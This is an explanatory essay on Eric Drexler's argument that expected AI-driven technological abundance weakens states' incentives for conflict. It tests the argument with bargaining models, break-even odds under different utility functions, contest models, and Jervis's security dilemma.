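# How expected technological abundance changes the incentives for conflict

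## What is the argument that expected abundance reduces conflict?

Expected abundance is the belief that technology will expand resources many times over within the period a decision covers. A few writers on technology and security argue that rivals who share this belief have less reason to fight over what exists today. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early books on nanotechnology, has developed this argument in the most detail, and he treats artificial intelligence (AI) as the technology that would cause the expansion. The argument bears on the much older question in political science and economics of why states fight when fighting harms both sides.

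### Two states and a fixed stock

If two states, A and B, divide a fixed stock of resources, any gain for A is an equal loss for B. Economists call this situation zero-sum. If the stock can grow, both states can gain. The expansion factor, R, is the future total divided by today's total, so growth of 50 percent gives R = 1.5. If today's total is 1 and each state holds half, an even split of the larger stock raises each state's holding from 0.5 to 0.75. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It would also be a Pareto improvement if A took all the growth and B kept its 0.5. A 90–10 split would not be, because A would hold 1.35 and B only 0.15, less than a third of what it started with.

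Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, uses growth of 50 percent to show that moderate growth does little to reconcile the two sides. Both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to grab a larger share. Much larger growth changes this. When the total, R, reaches 5, a tenth of it equals the half-unit that B held at the start, so beyond that point even a 90–10 split leaves both states richer than they were.

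A utility function gives the value an actor places on each amount of resources. Under a linear function, every extra unit adds the same value, while under a logarithmic function, every doubling does, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler uses the logarithmic form. With this form and a fixed stock of resources, the loser's loss may outweigh the winner's gain, but the two states still want opposite things.

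The argument concerns the effect of expecting abundance before it arrives. Cheap and plentiful energy would let a state do without its neighbour's oilfield, but a state that only expects such energy still needs oil this year, and oil is as scarce as before. Only its government's beliefs about the future have changed, so any effect on conflict must come through those beliefs. Drexler gives the example of the South China Sea, where several states dispute waters and islands. He argues that fighting over resources there would look absurd to governments that all knew great abundance was coming.

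### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets out the standard way political scientists ask why states fight over divisions like these. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the stock is 1, state A wins a war with probability p, and states A and B would lose c_A and c_B by fighting. If neither state is risk-seeking, both prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to a war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and the puzzle is why rational leaders ever fail to agree on a division within it.

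Fearon finds three reasons for war that are at least logically sound. States may have private information about their own strength or resolve, and a motive to exaggerate both. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one would have reason to break it later. Or the stakes may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon himself had doubts about indivisible stakes, since states can usually add a payment or link one dispute to another, and Powell (2006) went further, arguing that such cases are really commitment problems. *Causes of War*, a survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), leaves indivisible stakes aside and concentrates on the other two reasons. It reports that when states have private information about their military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the two sides can sign a binding treaty.

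### The argument in premises

Drexler does not number his steps, but the argument separates fairly cleanly into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Technology may expand resources many-fold within one decision horizon, the span of time over which a government weighs the results of a choice.
2. Seen from today's position, a larger share of so large a total adds little value to a moderate share.
3. An attempt to seize the larger share risks a conflict that could destroy the expansion itself.
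4. The actors understand all this before they commit themselves.

If these hold, the incentive to gamble on dominance weakens.

The decision horizon matters because ordinary growth has never had this effect. Drexler puts the usual pace of world growth at around 3.5 percent a year. At that pace, output takes about twelve years to grow by half and about two hundred years to grow a thousandfold, which is far longer than governments plan for. The premise therefore depends on technology compressing the expansion into a period that leaders think about. Drexler expects this because research and development consists of tasks that AI can increasingly automate, including the tasks involved in developing AI.

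The claim that a larger share adds little is harder to establish, because it does not follow from the logarithm alone. Moving from 50 to 90 percent of the total multiplies a state's holding by 1.8 whatever the total is, so under a logarithmic function that move has the same value at R = 1.5 as at R = 1,000. Its value shrinks only relative to the gain from the expansion. Drexler concedes the difficulty in a footnote. He observes that most people who live on $100,000 a year would be far keener to reach $200,000 than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million, although the two steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. He takes this to mean that the value of an outcome depends on the person's circumstances when judging it.

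He adds that the argument holds only if decision-makers in effect face a single decision about the whole transformation. That condition is hard to meet because governments mostly decide one budget or one border incident at a time. If growth reaches them as a long series of smaller choices, each state will judge each step from the position it has reached by then, and competition over shares may look about as sharp as before.

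A state that tries to take nearly everything endangers the expansion by giving everyone else a reason to resist. In the resulting fight, it could lose what it would have had anyway, and the fight could even end in global destruction. A state that aims for something its rivals regard as reasonably fair is more likely to get their support. The strength of this argument depends on the odds that a grab would succeed, which Drexler does not estimate.

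The cost terms in Fearon's model measure the cost of a war relative to the value of what a state could gain by winning it, so if victory brings little of value, they are large even when neither side expects much damage. If extra shares add little and war puts growth at risk, c_A and c_B are high and the bargaining range is wide. But Fearon's point was that a bargaining range already exists. Widening it helps states that misjudge one another, because they have more room for error. It helps less when a state doubts its rival's word, because that state worries about what today's bargain will be worth once the rival has grown stronger.

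### How the argument developed

Drexler wrote about abundance and conflict much earlier, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, though he did not yet connect them in this way. The book describes assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything from raw atoms, including copies of themselves. In its chapters on strategy, he suggests that whoever develops assemblers first should hand out limited versions that could make houses, cars and computers cheaply but that nobody could reprogram to make weapons. Other groups would then have less incentive to steal the unrestricted machines or develop their own.

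That is an early version of the later argument, but it depends on people already having the goods. Drexler also expected it only to buy time, because "the human urge for power" would eventually drive others to build assemblers. That caveat raises a difficulty for the later argument, since people who want power over others don't want it less when they are rich.

Where those chapters deal with expectation, they mostly suggest that it makes conflict more likely. Drexler warned that if Soviet leaders learned of an all-out Western programme, they would see a great threat and might "choose to attack while they still could". He thought a balance of power was unlikely to last, because with self-copying machines or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". For safety, he proposed that the democracies hold a comfortable lead, adopt policies that threatened no government's control of its own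 territory, and build automated defences that he called active shields. His plan did not rely on the prospect of shared wealth to restrain rivals.

Other early writing on nanotechnology was at least as gloomy. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a future in which commercial rivalry and secrecy give way to military rivalry and secrecy. The new technology then arrives as weaponry in an accelerating arms race instead of as medicine or a basis for new wealth. Mark Gubrud, in a conference paper archived by the Foresight Institute, expected sudden shifts in the balance of power and disputes over "the future of major resources" to end in rearmament and probably war. These scenarios don't prove what would happen, but they do show that informed people could take the same technology seriously and draw the opposite conclusion, largely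 because they expected it to bring weapons as well as wealth.

The argument appears in its present form in Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, given in London at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. "Paretotopian" is his word for futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. The talk added the decision horizon that spans the whole expansion, which he said was new in history. He also drew the strongest conclusion of any version of the argument, that the gains from trying to grab everything are negative once one allows for risk.

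Drexler makes the argument more carefully in his August 2024 essay, which has the same title as the talk. He writes that the expected value of a grab "decreases significantly" and that the losses from conflict "could easily outweigh" the gains. He also considers more than the size of each party's share. People can have enough of some things, and one person's use of an information good doesn't leave less for others. Rank is harder to address because growth cannot give everyone a higher place than everyone else, and he claims only that universal high living standards would soften the problem "to some degree".

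In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven articles written over two years, Drexler's conclusion is more modest again. Radical abundance, he writes, cannot eliminate competition but "can blunt incentives for existential gambles". He also gives uncertainty a larger role. No state can be confident of winning an AI race, he argues, because nobody can know how fast algorithms will advance, what rivals have developed in secret, or how a conflict between AI systems would go. That uncertainty might stop a state from betting everything on dominance whatever it believes about future wealth, so a critic could fairly ask how much of the restraint in this version comes from abundance and how much from uncertainty.

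### Foresight and security

Drexler attaches two large conditions to the argument. One is that the actors understand the prospect of abundance in advance, and he has never claimed that they do. In 2018 he said there was no overlap between the technologies that policymakers found credible and those that physics and engineering make realistic. Serious people could not discuss the realistic possibilities, so they could hardly plan for them.

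Drexler proposed that analysts prepare by working through milder versions of the same possibilities, such as cheap solar power or extensive automation, and by drafting agreements in unofficial talks between the countries concerned, which diplomats call track two. When events discredited the old assumptions, governments would already have a worked-out alternative, "with everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that it was worth trying. This mutual knowledge is essential because a government that understands the prospect, but thinks its rival does not, still has to prepare for the rival to grab what it can. In the later synthesis, Drexler requires somewhat less. He holds that a few groups of analysts could prepare such options while official policy remained competitive, and that leaders could turn to them late.

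The other condition concerns security. Abundance may remove a motive for attack, but a state still has to consider what a rival could do to it, especially a much richer one. Drexler accepts this, writing in the synthesis that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He says that escaping the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe, requires defences that work and ways to verify that nobody is preparing to strike. In the 2024 essay he states that defence can be stable even between states with very unequal resources, but he leaves the case for this outside the essay's scope while calling it central to the outcomes he hopes for. He gives some detail in the synthesis, where he describes selective disclosure between rivals and rapid deployment of purely defensive systems. Nobody has built such systems at the scale he has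 in mind, so this part of the case rests on engineering judgement about future capabilities.

Drexler also acknowledges that competition for resources is only one cause of war. He thinks that religion, ethnicity and grievance have gained considerable independence from whatever material rivalry first lay beneath them. If resource competition vanished tomorrow, he writes, its effects would "persist indefinitely". A sympathetic reader, in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, calls his overall approach "strategic judo" because it tries to arrange matters so that powerful actors pursue good outcomes out of self-interest. The same reader still wants to know which concrete actions would count as steps towards such a world, and whether anyone can write a realistic scenario of the strategic shift.

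## Does a larger prize make sharing better than seizing?

Drexler's example contains enough numbers to calculate what odds would make it worth trying to seize most of a greatly enlarged total, though he does not calculate them himself. States A and B start with 0.5 each, the total grows by a factor of R, and A can either accept half of the new total or try to take 90 percent of it. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares an R of 1.5 with an R of 1,000.

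### The thousandfold calculation

Drexler measures value with a logarithm. *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism* (Quiggin, 2023) traces this choice to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. If we set the value of A's present holding, 0.5, to zero, an amount x is worth ln(x/0.5) to A, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling adds about 0.69.

When R is 1,000, an equal share is 500, which is worth ln 1,000, or 6.91. A 90 percent share is 900, which is worth ln 1,800, or 7.50. A therefore gains 6.91 by sharing equally and only 0.59 more by taking 90 percent. When R is 1.5, an equal share is worth 0.405 and a 90 percent share is worth 0.993, so the difference is again 0.59, which is ln 1.8.

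With 50 percent growth, the extra 0.59 is nearly one and a half times what A gains by sharing, but with thousandfold growth it is about a twelfth of what A gains by sharing. In the thousandfold case, even B, left with a tenth of the larger total, would be 200 times richer than it is today.

Whether so small an extra gain is worth pursuing depends on what A would have left if it tried for 90 percent and failed.

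### Break-even odds

The break-even probability is the chance of success at which trying for the larger share is as good as accepting the equal one. If winning is worth W, sharing is worth S, and failing is worth F, this probability is (S − F)/(W − F).

Suppose that failure would leave A with what it has today, either because the conflict destroys the expansion or because everyone else shuts A out of it. Then F is 0, and under logarithmic utility the break-even probability is ln R / ln(1.8R). A should try for the larger share only if its chance of success is higher than this. The break-even probability is 0.41 when R is 1.5 and 0.92 when R is 1,000, where success must be about twelve times as likely as failure. On this assumption the argument works as Drexler describes it, but most of the increase comes by tenfold growth, when the probability is already 0.80. It is 0.89 for hundredfold growth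 and only 0.96 for a millionfold expansion.

Now suppose that the growth happens even if A loses the conflict, and that A then ends up with 10 percent of the new total. The break-even probability becomes ln 5 / ln 9, or 0.73. It no longer depends on R, so a thousandfold expansion gives A no more reason for restraint than a 50 percent one.

Which assumption fits better depends on how fragile the expansion is. A war that wrecked power stations and factories could set growth back by decades, but if the technical knowledge survived, growth might still come and a defeated state might get a small part of it. A failed attempt could also lead to either outcome. If it has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the expansion and otherwise leaves A with a tenth of it, the break-even probability for thousandfold growth is 0.78.

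Under linear utility, A needs a lower probability of success for seizing to be better than sharing. If failure leaves A at today's holding, that probability is 0.29 for an R of 1.5 and 0.56 for an R of 1,000. If failure leaves A with a tenth of the new total, A needs only even odds at any scale. The required probability rises with R in the first case because a failed attempt forfeits the growth, and at R = 1,000 there is far more growth to forfeit. Diminishing value strengthens this effect but isn't necessary for it, since extra units lose none of their value under linear utility.

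The 2018 version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* puts the risk-adjusted gains from a grab below zero, but this holds only for a state whose chances of success are below the break-even figure. A state that put its chances at 95 percent would still try to seize 90 percent of the thousandfold total.

The danger of global destruction also gives a state good reason for restraint, but most of that restraint would exist without the prospect of abundance. If failure would leave A with 1 percent of what it has today, the break-even probability under logarithmic utility is 0.89 with no growth and 0.95 with thousandfold growth.

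### Why the size of the total can drop out

The 0.73 is an instance of a general result. Economists often use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. *On the nature of the stock market* gives the formula as U(x) = x^(1−*a*)/(1−*a*), or ln x when *a* equals 1. The constant *a* measures how quickly extra resources lose value. When a holding grows by 1 percent, the value of the next unit falls by about *a* percent. Utility is linear when *a* is 0.

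If every possible outcome grows by the factor R, then every utility in the comparison grows by the factor R^(1−a), or, in the logarithmic case, rises by ln R. Neither change affects which option has the higher expected value. An actor of this kind stays "equally cautious regardless of its absolute wealth", and its break-even probability depends only on the shares at stake. These are the figures for three values of a:

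| How A values resources | Failure leaves today's holding, R = 1.5 | Failure leaves today's holding, R = 1,000 | Failure leaves a tenth of the new total, any R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a = 0) | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic (a = 1) | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Steeper than logarithmic (a = 1.5) | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The size of the expansion can matter, then, if some outcome stays fixed while the total grows, such as today's holding or A's immediate losses from fighting. Size can also matter if relative risk aversion changes with wealth. In *Risk Aversion and Portfolio Selection in a Continuous-Time Model (2008)*, a richer investor puts a smaller fraction of their wealth into the risky portfolio if relative risk aversion rises with wealth, and a larger fraction if it falls.

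Relative risk aversion rises as the total grows if wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose A has no use for anything beyond a certain amount, and would get half of the new total by sharing but only a tenth if it tried to seize more and failed. If half provides that amount and a tenth does not, A should refuse to try unless success is certain. If even a tenth provides it, A gains nothing by seizing more and loses nothing by failing, so the smallest cost of trying would deter it.

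An upper limit on utility doesn't by itself make sharing more attractive as the prize grows. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows that under a utility function with such a limit, the value of an extra unit eventually falls by more than half each time the amount doubles, whereas under a logarithm it falls by exactly half. Later doublings are therefore worth less than earlier ones, as Drexler wants. But the function with a = 1.5 has an upper limit and still obeys the scale result. The extra value of getting 90 percent rather than 50 percent shrinks from 0.42 when R is 1.5 to less than 0.02 when R is 1,000. The loss from getting 10 percent rather than 50 percent shrinks in the same proportion, so the break-even probability stays at 0.83.

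People's real choices are noisier than these formulas, so it is risky to apply a measure of their caution in ordinary decisions to a prize a thousand times larger. *Risk Aversion Reversals (2026)* examines models that combine constant relative risk aversion with random error in people's choices. These models predict that the people who are most cautious when stakes are small must become the least cautious when stakes are large, which is hard to believe. One replacement the paper suggests is a mixture of two constant relative risk aversion functions. An actor with this utility would grow bolder as all the payoffs scale up, because the function with the smaller a dominates at high levels of wealth, and that would weaken Drexler's case for sharing.

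### Judging one large step

Drexler responds to the constant logarithmic gap by arguing that people judge a large gain from their current position, so someone on $100,000 a year would care far more about reaching $200,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. This assumption may be unnecessary, because an ordinary utility function with a = 1.5 makes the lower doubling worth about 32 times as much as the higher one, regardless of the person's starting point. If he is right that the starting point matters, the restraint may not last, because the same person would presumably become keen on the second $100 million soon after getting used to the first.

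A larger problem with the reply is that comparing outcomes with present wealth makes the penalty for failure look smaller, as well as the reward for winning. Suppose a person with $100,000 in savings faces Drexler's thousandfold expansion. An equal share brings $100 million, a successful grab brings $180 million, and a failed grab that still leaves the person a tenth of the $200 million total brings $20 million. Someone who sees little difference between $180 million and $100 million may well see little difference between $100 million and $20 million, since all three are fortunes compared with $100,000. Seizing is then clearly worse than sharing only if failure means going back to $100,000.

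### How quickly wealth loses its value

A logarithm fits the evidence on well-being fairly well over ordinary incomes. In *Experienced well-being rises with income (2021)*, the happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth found that well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The slope was as steep for high earners as for low earners, with no plateau above $75,000 a year. He told Penn Today that two people earning $25,000 and $50,000 should differ in well-being by as much as two people earning $100,000 and $200,000.

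This finding and Drexler's guess about the two doublings can both be true, because Killingsworth compared people who already live on different incomes, while Drexler asks how a person on one income regards much larger incomes that he has never had.

Killingsworth's later paper, *Money and Happiness* (2024), compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of rich people, one of 49 and the other of 2,129. The rich were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. The gap in happiness between the rich and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle earners and the poor. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, while the richest groups came close to 6.

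That is consistent with diminishing value, because the gap between the rich and the middle is roughly what a logarithm predicts. If the step from poor to middle income is a tripling, from $25,000 to $75,000, a logarithm predicts a gap three times as large for someone with 27 times the middle income, or about $2 million a year. The comparison is also between different people, so it can't show that the money caused the difference.

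In some countries, life satisfaction may stop rising above a certain income. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) estimated the relationship between income and life satisfaction from survey responses by more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, without assuming its shape in advance as most earlier studies had. Life satisfaction tracked the logarithm of income over much of the range, then stopped rising at household incomes of about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in Britain, adjusted for household size. The American data showed no such plateau, but that survey grouped all incomes above $100,000 together, so a plateau above that level would have been hard to detect. If the European plateaus are real, they would help Drexler's argument by suggesting that some wants can be satisfied.

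None of this evidence covers anything close to a thousandfold increase in income. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues point out in *The Happiness of Millionaires* that general surveys contain very few rich people. In the German panel, only 0.67 percent of respondents had incomes above $120,000. The answer scales also have a maximum score. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) studied 109 countries using a scale of life evaluation that ends at 10. In their simplest estimate, each unit of the logarithm of income is associated with another 0.66 points. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would add 4.6 points, putting anyone who starts above 5.4 beyond the top of the scale. In the same data, a person's income rank within the country predicted well-being better than income itself, so some of the apparent benefit of money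 may come from status.

Estimates based on today's goods could understate how much wealth it would take to satisfy people's wants. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines economists in a society whose only consumption good is the horse. They could measure how much each additional horse adds to welfare, but they couldn't use those measurements to estimate the value of antibiotics or air travel. An expansion large enough to matter for Drexler's argument would surely bring new goods that today's estimates also leave out.

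The closest thing to a test of his reply is a study that asked people to imagine a single large change. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. According to Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, participants chose among eight imaginary lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the most popular choices were between $1 million and $10 million. In 86 percent of the countries, a majority thought $10 million or less would be enough.

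For a person like that, the three fortunes in the savings example are equally good. Even the failed grab leaves $20 million, twice what the person wants. But between 8 and 39 percent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get, and they tended to value power and success more than others did. The choices were hypothetical, and people might well want more once they had the money. The study therefore shows what people expect to want, which is the right thing to measure for an argument about expectations.

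Other researchers have estimated the value of a directly. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, used six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries and got values between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* used behaviour, such as saving and buying insurance, and the design of income taxes. Its central estimate is 1.5, and its confidence interval excludes 1. Killingsworth's straight line implies an a of exactly 1 if reported well-being is read as utility. For individuals, then, a is probably 1 or somewhat higher, at least at today's incomes.

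### What a larger prize does to the fight

So far the only cost of fighting considered has been the outcome of failure. Fighting also costs money and lives whoever wins, and as the stakes grow, that cost may become small in comparison. Fearon's two players each have an even chance of winning $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting, so both prefer any split between $30 and $70 to a fight. If the prize grows to $1,000 and the cost of fighting stays at $20, a fight is worth $480 to each of them, and only splits between $480 and $520 are better for both. That range is 4 percent of the prize, down from 40 percent, so a little optimism is enough to rule out a deal. If each player puts his own chance of winning at 53 percent, each expects $510 from a fight, and no split of the $1,000 will satisfy both. With the same optimism, many splits of the $100 still would.

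Gibaud and Weibull (2018), in *A Model of Wealth Accumulation*, find something similar in the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised to study animals competing for a resource. Two players compete for a prize worth v. If both play Dove, they split it, and if only one plays Hawk, that player takes it all. If both play Hawk, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning v or losing c. When v is less than c, a population where everyone plays Hawk with probability v/c is stable, because Hawk and Dove do equally well on average and no other strategy can spread. That probability rises with the size of the prize, and when v exceeds c, everyone always plays Hawk.

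When the prize, v, is 1 and the damage from a fight, c, is 4, players choose Hawk a quarter of the time, and one meeting in sixteen ends in a fight. Doubling the prize raises that to one in four, and at v = 4 every meeting ends in a fight. Long-run average wealth in the model rises until the prize is half of c, falls to zero as v approaches c, and recovers only when the prize is large enough to outweigh the damage from constant fighting. Gibaud and Weibull offer this as a possible explanation of why countries rich in natural resources have often grown slowly, though they call their assumptions "heroic simplifications".

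Both results depend on the cost of fighting, c, staying fixed as the prize, v, grows. If a fight would destroy a good part of the expansion, c grows along with v, so the ratio between them stays the same and fighting is just as frequent. The effect of a larger prize on the frequency of fighting therefore depends on how fragile the expansion is, as the break-even odds did.

Rivals can also choose how much to spend on winning. The usual model is the Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is V and the two sides spend x and y, the first side's expected return is Vx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If both sides do this, they spend equal amounts, so x = y = V/4. Together they spend half the prize, and each side's expected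 return is V/4, compared with V/2 from an equal split.

Sharing is twice as good as the contest whatever the size of the prize, so a larger prize doesn't make the contest proportionally worse, but it does justify spending more on it. A future prize of 1,000 would justify each side spending 250, while in Drexler's example each state has only 0.5 to spend today. Two states that value resources linearly would put everything they own into the contest once the expected prize exceeds 2.

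When additional holdings are worth less the more a state has, a larger prize need not increase spending on the contest. Suppose that each state pays for the contest out of its present 0.5, that the winner gets 90 percent of the future total and the loser 10 percent, and that both states apply the same utility function to present and future holdings and weight them equally. With linear utility, each state spends 60 percent of its present holding when R is 1.5 and all of it when R is 1,000. With logarithmic utility, each spends 35 percent in both cases, because the difference in utility between 90 percent and 10 percent of the total is the same however large the total is. As R rises from 1.5 to 1,000, spending falls from 33 percent of present holdings to about 2 percent with a = 1.5, and from 34 percent to about 9 percent with Layard and colleagues' 1.26.

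When the costs come now and the prize comes later, the effect of expected abundance depends on whether a is above or below 1. If a is above 1, expected abundance makes rivals fight less hard, which is roughly Drexler's conclusion, and the result doesn't depend on how people view a distant fortune. If a is below 1, rivals who expect riches fight harder for them. Awkwardly for his argument, the logarithm Drexler uses for illustration corresponds to a = 1, where the prospect of abundance has no effect.

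### From persons to states

The estimates of a describe how people value money for themselves. They also apply to a state if its government cares only about its citizens' living standards and divides its share evenly among them. Each citizen's income then grows in proportion to the state's share, and the government should be as cautious as its citizens.

Even for such a government, the national evidence complicates the case for sharing. *Economic development and emotional well-being* recounts the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that the United States grew much richer without any clear upward trend in average life satisfaction. Researchers still dispute this observation, and one explanation for it is that people compare themselves with those around them, who are also growing richer. If Easterlin was right, citizens would gain little from either an equal or a larger share of the expansion,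 so a government that risked losing the whole expansion by trying to seize more of it would put little of their happiness at risk.

Many governments want more than their citizens' comfort. Armed forces, territorial claims and the spread of a faith or an ideology can absorb almost any quantity of resources, and a government devoted to them may value the thousandth unit nearly as much as the first. Power over a rival depends on a state's share of resources, not on the total. Even if most of a country's citizens would be content with $10 million, its leaders may come from the minority who want as much as they can get. That minority also values power more, which presumably helps its members become leaders.

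This matters because the break-even odds are much lower under linear utility. A government that valued resources linearly, and expected a failed bid to leave it with a tenth of the new total, would need only slightly better than even odds to prefer seizing to sharing, whether it expected 50 percent growth or a thousandfold expansion.

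## If sharing is better for both, is it also the stable outcome?

A state deciding whether to seize or share has to reckon with a rival that faces the same decision. Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, sets this out as a game between two great powers. Each can cooperate by building forces meant only for defence, or seek domination by building superior offensive forces. In his table of payoffs, the state's own payoff comes first and its rival's second:

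| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| State seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The 95 stands for security and abundance on both sides. Drexler puts domination only 5 points higher because he thinks a larger share adds little when the total is so large. The logarithmic figures for a thousandfold expansion roughly support this, since an equal share was worth 92 percent as much as a 90 percent share. He admits in a footnote that the gap reflects only material welfare and "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary". The "±100?" reflects his view that nobody could predict the winner of an unrestrained AI arms race.

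### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the arms race is an even gamble between 100 and −100, worth 0 on average. If the rival cooperates, a state gets 100 by competing and 95 by cooperating. If the rival competes, the state gets 0 on average by competing and −100 by cooperating. Competing is better in both cases. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both compete and get 0 on average, although each would get 95 if both cooperated.

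Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although they would both do better if neither confessed. The choice would be the same if the arms race were worth any average between −100 and 95, instead of exactly 0.

If the states play once and cannot make a binding agreement, a temptation of 1 point would have the same effect as a temptation of 5. Most of the incentive to compete comes from fear. If a state sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will compete, competing is worth 14.5 points more than cooperating. Of those points, 4.5 come from the chance to exploit a cooperative rival and 10 come from protection against a hostile one.

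Drexler nevertheless claims that informed and rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. The table alone doesn't support this, because a state certain that its rival will cooperate still gets 5 more points by competing. His explanation of why states fail to cooperate suggests what he means. He argues that leaders dismiss cooperation because they think stable defence is technically impossible. Since neither side will accept subordination, an arms race looks to them like the only realistic option.

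If a state could always respond to a rival's bid for domination before falling behind, neither side could end up subordinate. Each state would then choose between cooperation worth 95 and a gamble worth 0, so cooperation would be clearly better. Drexler's claim therefore depends on states having time to respond.

### How much detection would be enough?

Suppose a cooperating state has probability q of detecting its rival's bid for domination in time, in which case both end up with 0. Competing against a cooperative rival then yields 100(1 − q) on average, which is no better than 95 once q reaches 5 percent.

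Abundance makes the required detection rate low. If domination were worth twice as much as cooperation, inspectors would have to catch half of all attempts at it to remove the temptation. With Drexler's numbers, they need to catch only one in twenty.

But a 5 percent chance of detection is enough only if each state is certain that the other intends to cooperate. Otherwise, a state should cooperate only if the chance that its rival is competing is below (q − 0.05)/0.95, where q is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt. That limit is about 5 percent when inspectors catch 10 percent of attempts, 47 percent when they catch half, and 89 percent when they catch nine in ten. Weak inspection can therefore remove the temptation to cheat for gain, but a state that distrusts its rival needs inspection good enough to protect it.

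### What is left when greed is gone

Abundance might remove the temptation. Suppose there is no detection, but cooperation is worth 100 and domination only 95, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each state now wants to cooperate if the other does. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each prefers stag to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will run after a rabbit has reason to leave first.

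If the rival competes with probability p, cooperating is worth 100 − 200p on average and competing is worth 95 − 95p. Cooperating is better only if p is below 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. A state that thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance its rival is arming should therefore arm too, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. If the rival can follow this reasoning, it has more reason to arm as well.

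Making domination less attractive raises this limit, but even if dominating a cooperative rival were worth nothing, a state should still arm once it thought its rival more likely than not to do so. Making the victim less vulnerable also raises the limit. With domination still worth 95, cutting the victim's loss from 100 to 10 would raise the limit to 33 percent, and a state that lost nothing by being exploited could cooperate no matter how likely its rival was to arm. The American political scientist Jervis considered fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He argued that states that could survive a broken agreement can wait to see what a rival does.

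Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. He argues that conflict in a prisoner's dilemma happens because the players can't commit to cooperating. In a stag hunt, he thinks rational players who correctly predicted each other would be unlikely to settle for rabbits. He worries more about players misjudging what the other will do or accept.

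### When one state's safety threatens another

Jervis argued that two things largely determine how bad the security dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying a rival's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. A state may then have to spend more than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive ones, or striking first may be safer than waiting.

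The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only to be safe can arm without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor reveals its plans by what it builds. Jervis combined the two into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
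| Weapons are distinguishable | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and there is warning of it | Doubly stable |

Leaders act on their beliefs about these conditions, which can be wrong. Before the First World War, European leaders thought attackers had a large advantage, so each side felt pressure to move first. But in the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

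Weapons are often hard to classify as offensive or defensive because their effect depends on how a state uses them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that new fortifications on Germany's western border would change the foreign policies of central European countries, because France would no longer be able to enter German territory. Jervis could find no simple definition that would always work, but he concluded that states can sometimes draw the distinction and that doing so brings great benefits.

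Drexler uses this framework to argue that advanced AI could move the world from Jervis's most dangerous combination to his most stable one, through mass production of defensive systems and inspection that shows they are defensive.

### Can defence win by numbers?

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler argues that with enough AI-run design and manufacturing, states could build defences in such numbers that existing offensive weapons would be useless and new ones not worth building. He does not assume that defensive weapons will be better, unit for unit, than offensive ones. He calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy attack and defence on a similar scale.

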